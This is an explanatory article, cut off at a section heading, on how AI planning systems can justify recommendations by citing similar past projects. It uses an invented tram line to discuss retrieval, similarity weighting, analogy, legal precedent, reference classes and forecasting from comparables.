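# Comparable-case explanations: justifying an AI recommendation by similar past projects

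## What a comparable-case explanation is and what it claims

A comparable-case explanation supports an AI system's recommendation for a planned project by describing how similar past projects turned out. If a city asks how to build a railway, for example, the system might list five earlier railways with its recommendation, giving the budget, final cost and opening date of each. A roofer reasons the same way when pricing a job from the last few roofs of the same size. With an AI system, though, software picks the cases, and the reader may have no other way to see how it reached its recommendation.

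Planners already draw on earlier projects, mostly from memory. The World Bank lends to governments for development projects, and its Independent Evaluation Group found that the projects it studied relied far more on tacit knowledge of previous or ongoing projects than on the formal lessons in completion reports. A reader who knows what to look for can check a list of named comparable projects, but not a planner's memory.

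### An invented tram line

Suppose that a city plans an 18 km tram line with a budget of €900m, or €50m per kilometre. (The city, its system and all the tram lines in this example are inventions.) The city can buy the work in two ways. Under a design-and-build contract, one firm or consortium designs the line and also builds it. Under separate contracts, the city hires designers and builders independently and has to make their work fit together itself. The city's planning system holds records of 60 completed tram lines, 30 with a design-and-build contract and 30 with separate contracts. It recommends a single design-and-build contract, and gives this reason:

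> Four of the five most similar past lines that used a design-and-build contract finished within 10% of budget.

Here, "within 10% of budget" means that the final cost was no more than 10% above the budget. The new line would meet that standard if it cost €990m or less.

### The parts of the explanation

The planned tram line is the *subject project*, the one the recommendation is about. The 60 stored records are the *case base*. *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025), a survey of the research field behind these systems, describes a case as a problem description, the solution applied and its outcome. For a tram line, the problem description might cover the length, the streets and the ground conditions. The solution is the contract, and the outcome is the final cost compared with the budget. The record must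 include all three. The system could not sort the lines without the contract, and without the final cost it could show that two lines were alike but not whether either went well.

*Retrieval* is the step that picks the *comparables*, the past projects cited in the explanation, out of the case base. It uses a *similarity measure*, a rule that scores how alike two projects are. In the tram example, retrieval also involves a filter. The system looked only at the 30 design-and-build lines and took the five that scored highest. The explanation leaves out the other 25 design-and-build lines and all 30 lines with separate contracts. The line most like the planned one in the whole case base may well have had separate contracts and come in under budget, and the sentence above would still be true.

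An *adjustment* is a change to a comparable's outcome to account for a known difference from the subject project. If one of the five lines went over budget because of a river bridge, and the new line crosses no river, an analyst might subtract the bridge's overrun before counting that line as a success or a failure. With only five comparables, a single adjustment can change the result from four out of five to five out of five, or to three. The tram explanation counts the outcomes as recorded, without adjustment, which amounts to assuming that the remaining differences between the lines do not matter.

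The last step is the *conclusion*, which goes from the outcomes to the recommendation. The city is choosing between two contracts, but the explanation gives results for only one. To get from "four of five finished near budget" to "choose design-and-build", a reader has to assume that similar lines with separate contracts did worse. They may have, but if four of the five most similar lines with separate contracts also finished within 10% of budget, the count gives the city no reason to prefer either contract.

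### Where the method comes from

Property appraisers have long used comparables and adjustments. To value a house, they find recent sales of similar houses nearby, add or subtract money for differences such as an extra bathroom, and estimate the value from the adjusted prices. Appraisers have some advantages over tram planners. Houses in the same street sell fairly often, and the outcome of interest is a single price known on the day of sale. Cities build few tram lines, and the final cost of each is known only years after the contract is chosen.

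In computing, the method goes by the name of *case-based reasoning*, which Pradeep and colleagues trace to the 1980s and 1990s. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza gave it its standard form in 1994 as a cycle of four steps. Schoenborn, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Case-Based Reasoning*, restate the cycle as follows:

- **Retrieve.** The system takes a description of the current situation and finds the best-matching cases in the case base.
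- **Reuse.** It proposes the solutions from those cases, with changes where it has rules for adapting them.
- **Revise.** A simulation or a human expert tests the proposal, and the feedback goes into a corrected version. A user might reject the first proposal because, for instance, the retrieved cases are not similar enough.
- **Retain.** The system may store the new case for later use.

In the tram example, the system retrieves five lines and reuses their contract type. The city's engineers can then object, and the new line eventually becomes record number 61. The delay is a limitation, because a record stored on the day of the decision has a problem and a solution but no outcome, and is of no use as a comparable until the line is finished. A help desk that works the same way can learn within the hour whether a fix worked.

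A system that runs this cycle can explain its output by citing the cases it used. Schoenborn and colleagues argue in the method's favor that its decisions always rest on specific cases and that a reviewer can see how much each attribute contributed to the result. They also point out that people use cases to explain the output of other systems. They call that practice "case-based explanation" and reserve "explainable case-based reasoning" for systems that explain their own output. Usage in the field is not settled. Pradeep and colleagues group together explanations that justify a decision by presenting similar past cases and explanations that use case-based techniques to lay out the reasoning process.

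The difference matters in practice for the city. Suppose a neural network trained on all 60 lines produced the recommendation, and a separate search then found five similar lines to print underneath. The text on the screen could be identical to the text from a system that only counted the outcomes of five lines.

### Three claims in one sentence

The tram system recommends design-and-build "because" four of five similar lines finished near budget. A reader can take that "because" in at least three ways.

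The explanation may make a **causal claim** that these five cases produced the recommendation. A *faithful explanation* reports what produced the system's output. If a separate process built the explanation after the output existed, it is a *post-hoc explanation*, and any causal claim it makes is false. Checking the claim requires looking inside the system to see what it retrieved and when, and testing whether the recommendation changes when the cited cases change. A city that bought the system as a sealed product may need the supplier's help to do this.

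It may be an **evidential claim** that the five cases are good grounds for choosing design-and-build, however the system reached its answer. An engineer with the 60 records and some knowledge of the lines could test this claim without examining the system. The engineer would check whether the five lines resemble the planned one in the ways that most affect cost, how lines with separate contracts fared, and whether the records omit lines that cities abandoned half-built.

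The explanation may instead make only an **illustrative claim**, which is that some lines were built in the way the system recommends. Its purpose is to help the reader picture what the advice involves. This claim has much weaker requirements: the lines have to exist, the figures have to be right, and the wording should not suggest a stronger conclusion. A description of one line can serve as an illustration, but the tram sentence fails on the wording because most readers will treat "four of the five" as a success rate.

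Either the causal or the evidential claim can be true when the other is false. Suppose a system retrieved past lines by the colour of their trams and copied whatever contract those lines had used. It could cite them with perfect faithfulness, but they would be worthless as evidence. The opposite case is more likely in practice. A neural network gives the advice, and a separate search finds five lines that happen to be the ones a careful engineer would have chosen. The city then has decent evidence for this decision, but it has learned nothing about how its system works and has no reason to expect equally good cases to support the next recommendation.

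Following a 2005 paper by Sørmo and co-authors, Schoenborn and colleagues list transparency and justification as separate goals of explanation. Transparency concerns how the system reached its answer and justification concerns why the answer is a good one, but a system can easily give one to a user who wants the other.

Readers may not work out unaided which claim a justification is making. Schoenborn and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Cunningham and co-authors on predictions of blood alcohol level, in which users preferred an explanation by cases to one by rules or to none. The task was far from public works, and the preference does not show whether the cases deserved it. But if cases appeal to readers whichever claim they are meant to support, the writer of the justification needs to choose one claim and word it accordingly. The tram system could express the causal claim as "The system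 compared the outcomes of these five lines and chose the contract on that basis." It could express the evidential claim as "Similar lines with this contract finished near budget more often than similar lines without it", followed by both sets of figures. An illustration could open with "One example of a line with this contract is", and stop after describing it.

### What planning tools do at present

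Development banks have begun to apply AI tools to their records of past work. The invented tram system recommends a course of action and cites similar past projects as the reason. Judging by how their owners and the press describe them, none of the three tools below does both.

The closest example on the citing side is LessonsBot, from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which finances projects in more than 30 economies. According to the EBRD's *Annual Evaluation Review 2025*, the bank launched the tool in 2025 after its evaluators had concluded that staff did not systematically look up or apply lessons from earlier work. Users can ask it questions in ordinary language, and it answers from more than 300 published evaluation reports, the EBRD's own since 2014 and others from other development banks. Its answers include references that open the underlying report at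 the exact page, according to *Learning the lessons* (Wall, 2026), an article on the website of Microsoft, whose cloud service the tool runs on.

LessonsBot therefore retrieves material from evaluation reports, which are often not about just one project. Of the eight reports that the EBRD's evaluators delivered in 2025, one dealt with a single project (customs digitalisation in Moldova), and most of the others covered a country, a theme or a bank-wide strategy. A banker who asks about tram lines may get a sound general lesson about urban transport but no comparable project.

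The tool provides information but does not make recommendations. Wall quotes the EBRD's head of adoption and training: "The responsibility lies with the human." The EBRD's review, which draws on LessonsBot, likewise attributes all analysis and final judgments to its human authors. The banker therefore makes the evidential claim, and the page references help a colleague check it. Use is still modest. Staff and outside users asked 1,944 questions between June and December 2025, with about 41 people active in an average month. In the bank's survey of 159 staff, managers and board members, 45% found the tool useful to a large or some extent and 40% had no opinion. Wall reports that around three quarters of users see gains such as higher productivity, but this figure comes from an internal survey, relayed by a vendor. Neither source measures whether projects turned out better.

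The World Bank's Project IQ, a platform for managing procurement (the buying of works, goods and services for a project), looks like the reverse. The Nation Thailand (2026) reports a talk by Michael Osborne, a procurement specialist at the bank, who said that the platform's AI analyses data from more than 15,000 World Bank projects to predict risks and flag problems early. It also drafts terms of reference and the reports that evaluate contractors' proposals, which come close to recommendations even if an official signs them. Yet the newspaper mentions no past project that the platform shows to a user as the reason for a warning. If it works as described, thousands of past projects shape the output and the user sees none of them. Osborne said that procurement delays in the Pacific pilot fell by as much as 87%, and that one project stuck at 2% completion for years reached nearly 18% within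 nine months. The 87% is the best result rather than the typical one, and the stuck project is a single case with no comparison.

*ImpactAI*, a poster paper by Wang from August 2026, describes a tool, also from the World Bank, that retrieves studies from a database of randomised controlled trials. These trials assign people or places by lot to receive a programme or go without it. A team preparing a welfare project might ask what cash transfers do for women's empowerment in South Asia. The tool identifies the programme type, outcome and region in the question and finds trials whose records match. It puts their results on a common scale and averages them with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study. A language model then writes an answer from the retrieved papers alone, citing a source for each claim, and the tool is meant to report when the evidence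 is too thin. Wang's abstract also lists systematic reviews and project documents among the sources, but the description of the database mentions only trials.

A trial includes a group that did not get the treatment, which the tram explanation lacked. Where a trial is possible, it therefore gives better evidence about cause than a handful of finished projects, but no city will award its tram contract at random. The World Bank's *Development Impact Group* page presents ImpactAI as a remedy for arguing from past projects, on the grounds that policymakers' heavy reliance on past experience when deciding what to finance limits their foresight. Wang calls the tool decision support, not a replacement for expert judgment. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page, the initial version does not include predictive models, which the team is still developing.

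## Choosing which past projects count as comparable

The tram system labels its five lines "the most similar", but any two tram lines are alike in many ways. They might share a track gauge, a tram supplier, a number of stops or the decade they opened in. For predicting how the final cost will compare with the budget, a shared feature matters only if it bears on that outcome. The colour of the trams doesn't, but the proportion of track laid in streets probably does, because builders often have to move the pipes and cables under a road before laying rails. Which features matter also depends on the outcome, so two lines that serve similar suburbs may be good comparables for passenger numbers but poor ones for construction cost.

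### Features that settle the outcome

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Davies and Russell compare two 1982 Mustang hatchbacks of the same version, one owned by Bob and the other by John. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but if John's car is red, Bob's could still be any colour. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, so the degree of similarity cannot explain why only the first argument works. It works because make, model, engine, condition and year determine a car's value but not its colour.

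Davies and Russell call this kind of background knowledge a *determination rule*. A set of features F determines an outcome G if any two cases that agree on F also agree on G, or in symbols, F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y) for all x and y. The rule does not give the price of any car, so Bob still needs to know what John's is worth, and the past case provides that information. If the city had a formula that turned length and street share into a final cost, it could apply the formula directly and would not need comparables.

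Their program for reasoning this way starts with the rule, then looks for a case. In one example, it has to work out what language Jack speaks. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is Italian, male and six feet tall, and speaks Italian. Jill is British, female and five feet ten, and speaks English. Giuseppe shares more features with Jack than Jill does, but the program has a rule that nationality determines native language (with an exception for the Swiss), so it ignores sex and height, finds Jill and answers "English".

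An AI system for tram projects could work in the same order, first establishing which features determine whether a line overruns and then searching for past lines that match on those features. Davies and Russell point out that experts can often list the factors behind an outcome even when they cannot state a full theory of it. For example, an engineer who cannot write a cost formula may still know that streets, ground conditions and late design changes account for most overruns.

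However, a strict determination rule is rarely available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of medical researchers testing drugs on animals without knowing every attribute that might affect the result. Tram planners are in the same position, since two lines could match on every recorded feature and still have very different overruns. Davies's *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) proposes a statistical counterpart of the rule, called "uniformity". Tram planners can hope for at most a weaker relation of that kind, in which a project's features narrow the likely range of overruns but don't determine the exact figure.

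### What philosophers require of an analogy

John Stuart Mill wrote that if two things agree on nine of ten known properties, the chance that they agree on a further one is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to this kind of counting that apply directly to lists of past projects. First, nobody can say how many properties a thing has, so the ratio depends on how one counts them ("built in streets" could be one property of a tram line or a dozen). Second, the known properties are not a random sample, because people pick similarities or differences depending on whether they are arguing for or against the comparison.

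In a 1966 book on analogy in science, the philosopher Mary Hesse judged analogies by three conditions rather than by the number of similarities. The two cases must have some observable similarities. In the known case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer in the new case. No known difference between the cases may affect the properties essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. On Hesse's account, this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

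According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal condition and the condition on differences are broadly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, but his argument was still reasonable. Which differences are essential also depends on what one is trying to infer. The suburbs, for example, matter to an inference about passengers but not to one about cost.

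Paul Bartha's 2010 account sets two conditions for drawing a conclusion about a new case from a past one. *Prior association* requires a clear connection in the past case between the shared features and the outcome. *Potential for generalization* requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would prevent it.

For the tram contract, the first condition requires us to explain why design-and-build kept the past lines near budget. One explanation might be that a single firm had to absorb the cost of every clash between its designers and its builders. That only makes sense if the city had settled what it wanted before signing, because a firm can usually charge for changes the client asks for later. So a settled specification is a critical feature of those past lines. If the new city plans to keep redesigning its stations after signing,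 the analogy fails, even if the lines closely match in length and street share.

Bartha argues that an analogy that meets his conditions shows that a conclusion is plausible enough to investigate. He does not claim that it yields a probability, so a city that wants to know how likely an overrun is also needs a distribution of outcomes.

### Surface likeness and what people remember

The psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguishes *surface* similarity, between the things themselves, from *structural* similarity, between the ways events relate to one another. Two tram lines with the same supplier in cities of the same size are similar on the surface. A tram line and a district heating network may look nothing alike but share a structure if, in both projects, crews dug up old streets, found unmapped pipes, and had to redesign the work while the contractor waited. Someone planning a tram line and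 worried about overruns could learn more from the heating network than from the other tram line.

People are poor at recalling cases of the second kind. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) describes studies by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in which participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation when a beam strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy flesh around it. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different sides. About 10% of people find it unaided. About 30% of those who had first read a story about soldiers converging on a fort found it. The figure rose to about 75% when the experimenters hinted that the story might help, so many participants remembered the useful case but did not think of it without a hint.

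Gentner and colleagues had people read a large set of stories and later a second set, and write down any earlier story that came to mind. Some of the new stories resembled an old one in characters and events, and others in causal structure. Which stories people recalled depended mainly on similar characters and events. But when they rated how well conclusions from one story would carry over to the other, their ratings followed the causal structure. A further experiment ruled out the possibility that they had forgotten this structure, because they could use it to pick the right match when given a choice.

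Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a study by Trench and Minervino that responds to critics' objection that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike real life. The study used films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue a case by analogy in a situation that matched the plot of a film. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not.

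Still, cases that look alike in ordinary life often share a structure too, so a planner who thinks first of other tram lines will often think of useful ones. In one study, expert mathematicians often began with a superficially similar problem, as novices did, but rejected it more quickly. Comparing cases also seems to help. Gentner reports that setting two cases side by side makes their common structure more salient and easier to transfer, and *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) links abstracting that structure to better recall of past events that share it. Whoever writes up a finished tram line could therefore record the chain of causes in general terms ("unmapped pipes led to redesign during construction") beside the name of the street where it happened.

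Shared structure is not sufficient either, because it also matters whether each shared feature supports or weakens the conclusion. Gentner's theory favours analogies that match whole systems of linked relations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, so early Mars was probably the better candidate.

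### Scoring likeness with a weighted distance

Software needs a rule that it can compute. For records with numerical fields, a common one is a *weighted distance*. The system takes the difference between two projects on each feature, divides it by that feature's standard deviation (a measure of how much the feature varies across the case base), multiplies by a weight and adds up the results:

> distance = w₁ × (difference in length ÷ standard deviation of length) + w₂ × (difference in street share ÷ standard deviation of street share)

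The division puts kilometres and percentage points on one scale. Without it, a feature could dominate the score only because its units produce large numbers. All differences count as positive, and a smaller total means a closer match.

Suppose the planned tram line is 18 km long with 80% in streets, and the case base holds two candidates. Line A is 17 km long with 30% in streets. Line B is 27 km long with 75% in streets. The standard deviations are 6 km and 20 percentage points.

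| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in length | 1 km | 9 km |
| Divided by 6 km | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Difference in street share | 50 points | 5 points |
| Divided by 20 points | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| Distance with both weights at 1 | 2.67 | 1.75 |
| Distance with weights of 0.75 (length) and 0.25 (streets) | 0.75 | 1.19 |

B is the closer match with equal weights, but A is closer when length gets three quarters of the weight. If the two weights add up to 1, the order flips when the weight on length passes about 0.63. The three tram lines don't change at that point, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer one side of it to the other.

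Each feature's weight should reflect how strongly it affects the outcome. If past overruns rose steeply with street share and hardly at all with length, a weight of 0.75 on length would be a mistake. An analyst can ask engineers to estimate these effects or estimate them from the 60 past lines, although 60 records will support only a few weights. Either way, the analyst should set the weights before looking at how the candidates turned out. If A finished on budget and B ran far over, someone who knew this and wanted the tram line approved could choose weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the explanation would still truthfully call A "the most similar line". A reader can guard against this by asking whether the same lines rank as most similar under other defensible weights.

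The standard deviations act as a second, less visible set of weights. If the city added a few very long regional lines to the case base and the standard deviation of length doubled to 12 km, B's 9 km difference would shrink from 1.50 to 0.75 standard deviations, with the weights unchanged. The same can happen if a system computes the standard deviations from the 30 design-and-build lines rather than from all 60.

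A weighted sum also treats the features as separate. The new line has 14.4 km of track in streets (80% of 18 km), line A has 5.1 km and line B has about 20.3 km. If the amount of street work drives the overrun, projects should be compared on kilometres of street track, and B is closer to the new line than A is (a difference of 5.9 km, against 9.3 km). This feature can be calculated from the case base, but it won't affect the weighted sum until someone adds it as a column. Features that nobody recorded are a harder problem, because no choice of weights can account for them.

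Finally, the distance has no direction, so a line 9 km longer than the new one scores the same as a line 9 km shorter, although the longer line was probably the harder job.

### Comparing descriptions with text embeddings

Most records of past projects are prose, and filling in columns for hundreds of old reports takes time. A *text embedding* avoids that work. A language model converts each description into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content get similar lists. The system treats each list as an arrow in a many-dimensional space and scores two projects by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way.

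This method loses the one advantage the weighted distance has for a reviewer, which is that the weights are visible. An embedding has no entry for street share that an engineer could adjust. It reflects whatever the model picked up from the text, including the supplier's name and the consultant's house style. Two reports may also score as nearly identical even though one puts 80% of the track in streets and the other 8%, because those figures differ by only one character.

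*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), which connects research on language processing with cognitive science, points out that the useful case may have little or no surface likeness to the problem at hand, the same obstacle Gentner found in people. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) tested embedding search when surface and structural similarity differ, using mathematics problems and records of software agents doing household tasks. When the structurally matching mathematics problem was heavily disguised, the search never ranked it first, though it still appeared further down the list. On the household tasks, the test counted a record as correct only if it did not involve the same object and container as the query. The search then did worse than picking at random, which suggests that it was matching the literal nouns.

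Reports on public works are not much like mathematics problems or household tasks, and their surface and structure may well agree more often. The study also found no harm to a model's answers from bad retrieval, since deliberately bad and ideal retrieval led to indistinguishable results. However, the model's score without retrieval depended largely on whether its answers had been cut short, which left almost nothing for better retrieval to improve. Even when a bad match doesn't change the recommendation, it damages a comparable-case explanation because the reader relies on the retrieved cases themselves.

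The right answer was in the list but ranked too low, so reordering the list could help. Gentner and colleagues proposed a two-stage model of memory, nicknamed "many are called but few are chosen", in which a quick search by overall likeness finds candidates and a slower comparison of their structure chooses among them. A planning system can similarly use an embedding search to find 50 candidates in an archive of thousands, then compare those 50 on the features that drive cost. The second stage has to compare something other than vocabulary. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, reordering the results by word overlap improved retrieval for the household tasks but worsened it for mathematics. The city has only 60 tram lines, so it can skip the first stage and compare every line on the features that matter.

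Retrieval also depends on what text is embedded. *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) tested the retrieval of teaching analogies and found that adding the parts of each concept to its name consistently improved the results, while adding background text had mixed effects. Nobody seems to have tested this on project records, but if the result carries over, embedding a short breakdown of the work ("14 km of street track, pipes moved by a separate contractor, depot on polluted land") would work better than embedding the introduction to the completion report.

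### Arguing from precedent

Lawyers have compared cases for centuries without a distance formula. In 1932 the House of Lords, then the highest court in Britain, held a manufacturer liable to a woman who had fallen ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. One ground was that she could not have inspected the contents. A court later applied the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. Another court declined to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift resembles a crane far more than it resembles a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts compared the cases by whether the injured person could have checked for the defect.

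*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) notes that lawyers cite cases with the outcome they want and similar cases that came out the other way, to show which facts made the difference. HYPO, an early program that Kevin Ashley described in 1990, applied this style of argument to trade secret disputes. It recorded which features of a case favoured each side, cited precedents for one side, then looked for differences and opposing precedents that the other side could use in reply.

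The theory of *precedential constraint* makes the comparison exact. It assumes we know which values of each feature, or *dimension*, favour which outcome. If a precedent had a given outcome, and the new case is at least as favourable to that outcome on every dimension, then the new case should have the same outcome. For example, a court that awarded damages on weak facts should also award them when the facts are stronger.

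Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma adapted the theory to explain the decisions of machine-learning systems, treating the training data as precedents. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (2022), by van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, refines this approach. The explanation takes the form of a dispute. One side cites a precedent with the same outcome as the decision. The other side can point to dimensions on which the new case is weaker, or cite a precedent with the opposite outcome. The first side can reply that the new case's strengths compensate for its weaknesses. The explanation is post hoc because the dispute takes place after the system has decided.

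In the tram example, assume that long lines and lines with a lot of street track are more likely to overrun. Suppose first that both past lines finished within 10% of budget.

- Line A (17 km, 30% in streets) gives the new line no support. The new line is 1 km longer and has far more street track, so it is weaker on both dimensions, and an easier job that went well says little about a harder one.
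- Line B (27 km, 75% in streets) gives it considerable support. The new line is much shorter and is weaker only by five points of street share. Its lower total of street track, 14.4 km against about 20.3, is a fair argument that the length compensates.

If both lines ran over budget, line A becomes the stronger precedent, because it went over despite being slightly shorter than the new line and having much less street track. Line B becomes weaker evidence, since its overrun may have come from the extra 9 km. The weighted distance misses this difference because it gives a past line the same score whether that line succeeded or failed. With three quarters of the weight on length, it would also present line A to the city as the best evidence of success.

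However, the method has trouble with small differences. Prakken and Ratsma's definition of the best precedent left averages of 82, 76 and 106 equally good candidates per decision on three datasets. Van Woerkom and colleagues prefer the precedent with the fewest dimensions on which the new case is weaker, and break ties by the number of exact matches, which reduced the averages to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6. They call their definition "somewhat ad-hoc", and the tram lines show one reason why. A gap in street share counts as one weaker dimension whether it is five points or 50. Line A loses on length by one kilometre, a difference that wouldn't concern an engineer. An analyst could treat lengths within, say, 2 km as equal, but choosing that tolerance is another judgment, as is deciding which strengths compensate for which weaknesses.

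A more basic difference is that courts must follow precedent, while a tram line that finished near budget does not bind later projects and may have been lucky. A case base of 60 lines is quite likely to include an easy line that overran and a hard one that did not. Applied strictly, the rule then implies both outcomes for every line between those two in difficulty. The "at least as favourable" test is therefore more useful to planners for judging what a single comparable can support than for predicting an outcome.

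### How narrow the group should be

However a system measures likeness, it has to decide how many of the most similar projects to include. This question becomes pressing when the outcomes of the chosen projects serve as a distribution for the subject project, which makes the group a *reference class*. In 1876 the logician John Venn considered the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Men of fifty, Englishmen and consumptives each have a different death rate, and the rates alone don't show which group is the right one for Smith. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of it arise for all the main accounts of probability, not only for those that define a probability as a frequency within some group.

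The planned tram line belongs to several classes: all tram lines, design-and-build lines, lines mostly in streets, and large projects by the same city government. Lines in a narrower class are more alike, but there are fewer of them. Matching on contract type alone cuts the case base from 60 lines to 30. If each further feature halves the remainder, matching on three more leaves about four lines.

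Five lines are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if the system's five lines were a random sample from a large population of similar ones, which is a generous assumption, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. If 24 of 30 lines had succeeded, the rate would still be 80%, but the interval would narrow to about 61% to 92%. However, the 30 would include lines across open fields, which are a poor guide to digging up city streets, so the more precise estimate would describe a slightly different kind of project.

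The philosopher James Franklin proposes using the class of all cases that share every relevant feature with the new one, where a feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it. This rules out a class such as lines with red trams, because a tram's color has no bearing on the outcome. The trade-off remains, however, because the final cost of a tram line varies with so many things that few or no past lines would share all of them.

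In practice, an analyst has to define the class of comparable projects by only the two or three features with the strongest effect, and say so. It also helps to calculate the success rate for a narrower and a broader class. The choice of class hardly matters if the rates are close. If they are far apart, a writer who chooses the class after seeing the rates can often find one that supports the recommendation, so the city should see both figures and the reason for preferring one.

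### Projects with no close precedent

Sometimes even the broadest sensible class is empty. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so cost estimators have no past plants to compare a new one with. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) describes how programmes such as STEP, the British project for a prototype plant, instead assemble a mixed reference class from fields with similar novelty and complexity, including nuclear fission, large scientific facilities such as CERN, space missions and major transport works. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that risks in one field may not carry over to another, but they see no other practical way at present to base early corrections for optimism on evidence.

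Bartha's conditions help show what such a mixed class can support. A space telescope and a fusion plant have almost no parts in common, but they may share a mechanism in which engineers underestimate the work of making new kinds of component and fitting them together. The closest relatives of a fusion plant offer some evidence for this mechanism. The United States cancelled an experimental fusion device, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, after its costs had climbed well above early estimates that outside reviewers had validated. According to Woodruff and colleagues, later analyses found that planners had severely underestimated how hard the new components would be to manufacture, rework and check. A mixed class can therefore be reasonable evidence that a first fusion plant will cost more than its budget, but it isn't evidence about the price of a magnet. A motorway included only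 for its size would need some other link to the outcome.

The available records also limit the comparison. Public data often include only the cost at the final investment decision and at completion, while early estimates and detailed risk registers stay private. An analyst who included a past project because of its novelty can then see that it overran but may not be able to tell whether novelty was the cause.

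Retrieval software makes the absence of precedent easy to overlook, because a search for the five nearest cases always returns five cases. Suppose that the city moved a third of its tram line into a tunnel under a harbour and that none of the 60 past lines had a tunnel of any length. The system would still list five lines, and with no column for tunnels their scores might not change at all. The system therefore needs rules for declining to cite a past project, and its owners should set them before the first search. The accounts above suggest several:

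- Decline if nobody can say how the shared features affected the past outcome. This is Bartha's first condition, and it excludes most matches on region, supplier or wording.
- Decline if the new project has a feature that would break that connection and nobody can estimate an adjustment for it. The harbour tunnel is such a feature.
- Do not cite a past success if the new project is harder in every relevant respect. Van Woerkom and colleagues require a citable precedent to have the same outcome as the new case and to leave the new case at least as favourable on one dimension or more. They call this quite a weak requirement, yet line A fails it as a precedent for success.
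- Decline if the distance exceeds a limit fixed in advance, even when that leaves three comparables, or none, where the screen has room for five.

If the city cites no whole project as comparable, it could still compare the 12 km on the surface with past tram lines and the 6 km under the harbour with past tunnels, choosing each set by the features that drive that part's costs. The join between the two parts would still have no precedent, and overruns can start there too. The explanation could then read: "No past tram line in our records includes a tunnel, so we compared the surface section with five tram lines and the tunnel with four road and rail tunnels. We found no precedent for the join between them."

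## Turning the comparables into a forecast

If the city accepts the system's five tram lines as comparable, it still has to turn their outcomes into a cost forecast for its own line. One of the five finished 2% under budget, and the others went over by 4%, 8%, 9% and 45%. The explanation is correct that four of them came within 10% of budget. But the average overrun is 12.8%, which would take the new line from €900m to about €1,015m, above the €990m upper limit for "within 10%".

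The median, or middle value, of the five overruns is 8%, which gives a forecast of €972m. If the five lines are a fair guide, the new line is as likely to cost more than that as less. The average is higher because it reflects the size of the one large overrun, which should matter to a city that has to pay for such an overrun.

### Averaging by similarity

A plain average counts all five lines equally. A common refinement gives more weight to the closer matches:

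> forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

The forecast is the average of the comparables' outcomes, weighted by their similarity to the subject project. Suppose the five lines have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and their overruns, in the same order, were 4%, 9%, −2%, 8% and 45%. The forecast is 36.7 ÷ 3.5, or 10.5%. If the 4% line and the 45% line swapped places, it would be 15.2%. Dropping the 45% line from the original list would lower the forecast to 4.7%, so including that line affects the forecast more than where it ranks.

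The analyst also needs a rule for turning distances into similarity scores. The weighted distance in the previous section put line B at 1.75 from the new line and line A at 2.67. If similarity is one divided by distance, B gets 60% of the weight and A gets 40%. If it is one divided by distance squared, B gets 70% and A gets 30%. Both rules are common, and an analyst can choose between them only by checking which would have forecast past lines better.

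A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the cases it averages. If the new line is a harder job than all five comparables, the forecast could be too low whatever the weights.

### Adjusting each comparable

Property appraisers deal with this problem by adjusting each comparable's outcome before they average. If the river bridge accounts for 15 points of the 45% overrun, the adjusted overrun for that line is 30%. The average of the five then falls from 12.8% to 9.8%, and the forecast for the new line is €988m, just inside the limit.

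The line that finished 2% under budget may have had only 30% of its track in streets, compared with 80% for the new line. If, judging by past lines, every extra 10 points of street share adds 2 points of overrun, that line's figure needs to rise by 10 points, from −2% to 8%. This raises the average to 11.8% and the forecast to €1,006m. An analyst should therefore list the differences in both directions, for all the comparables, before calculating any adjustments, because anyone who wanted the tram line approved would be tempted to stop after those that lower the forecast.

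The street adjustment also assumes a linear relationship of 2 points for every 10, whether the share rises from 0 to 10% or from 70 to 80%. That may be roughly right for a small gap, but over a gap of 50 points it's a guess, and the guess matters most for the comparables that need the largest adjustments.

### Adjusting in steps along a model's predictions

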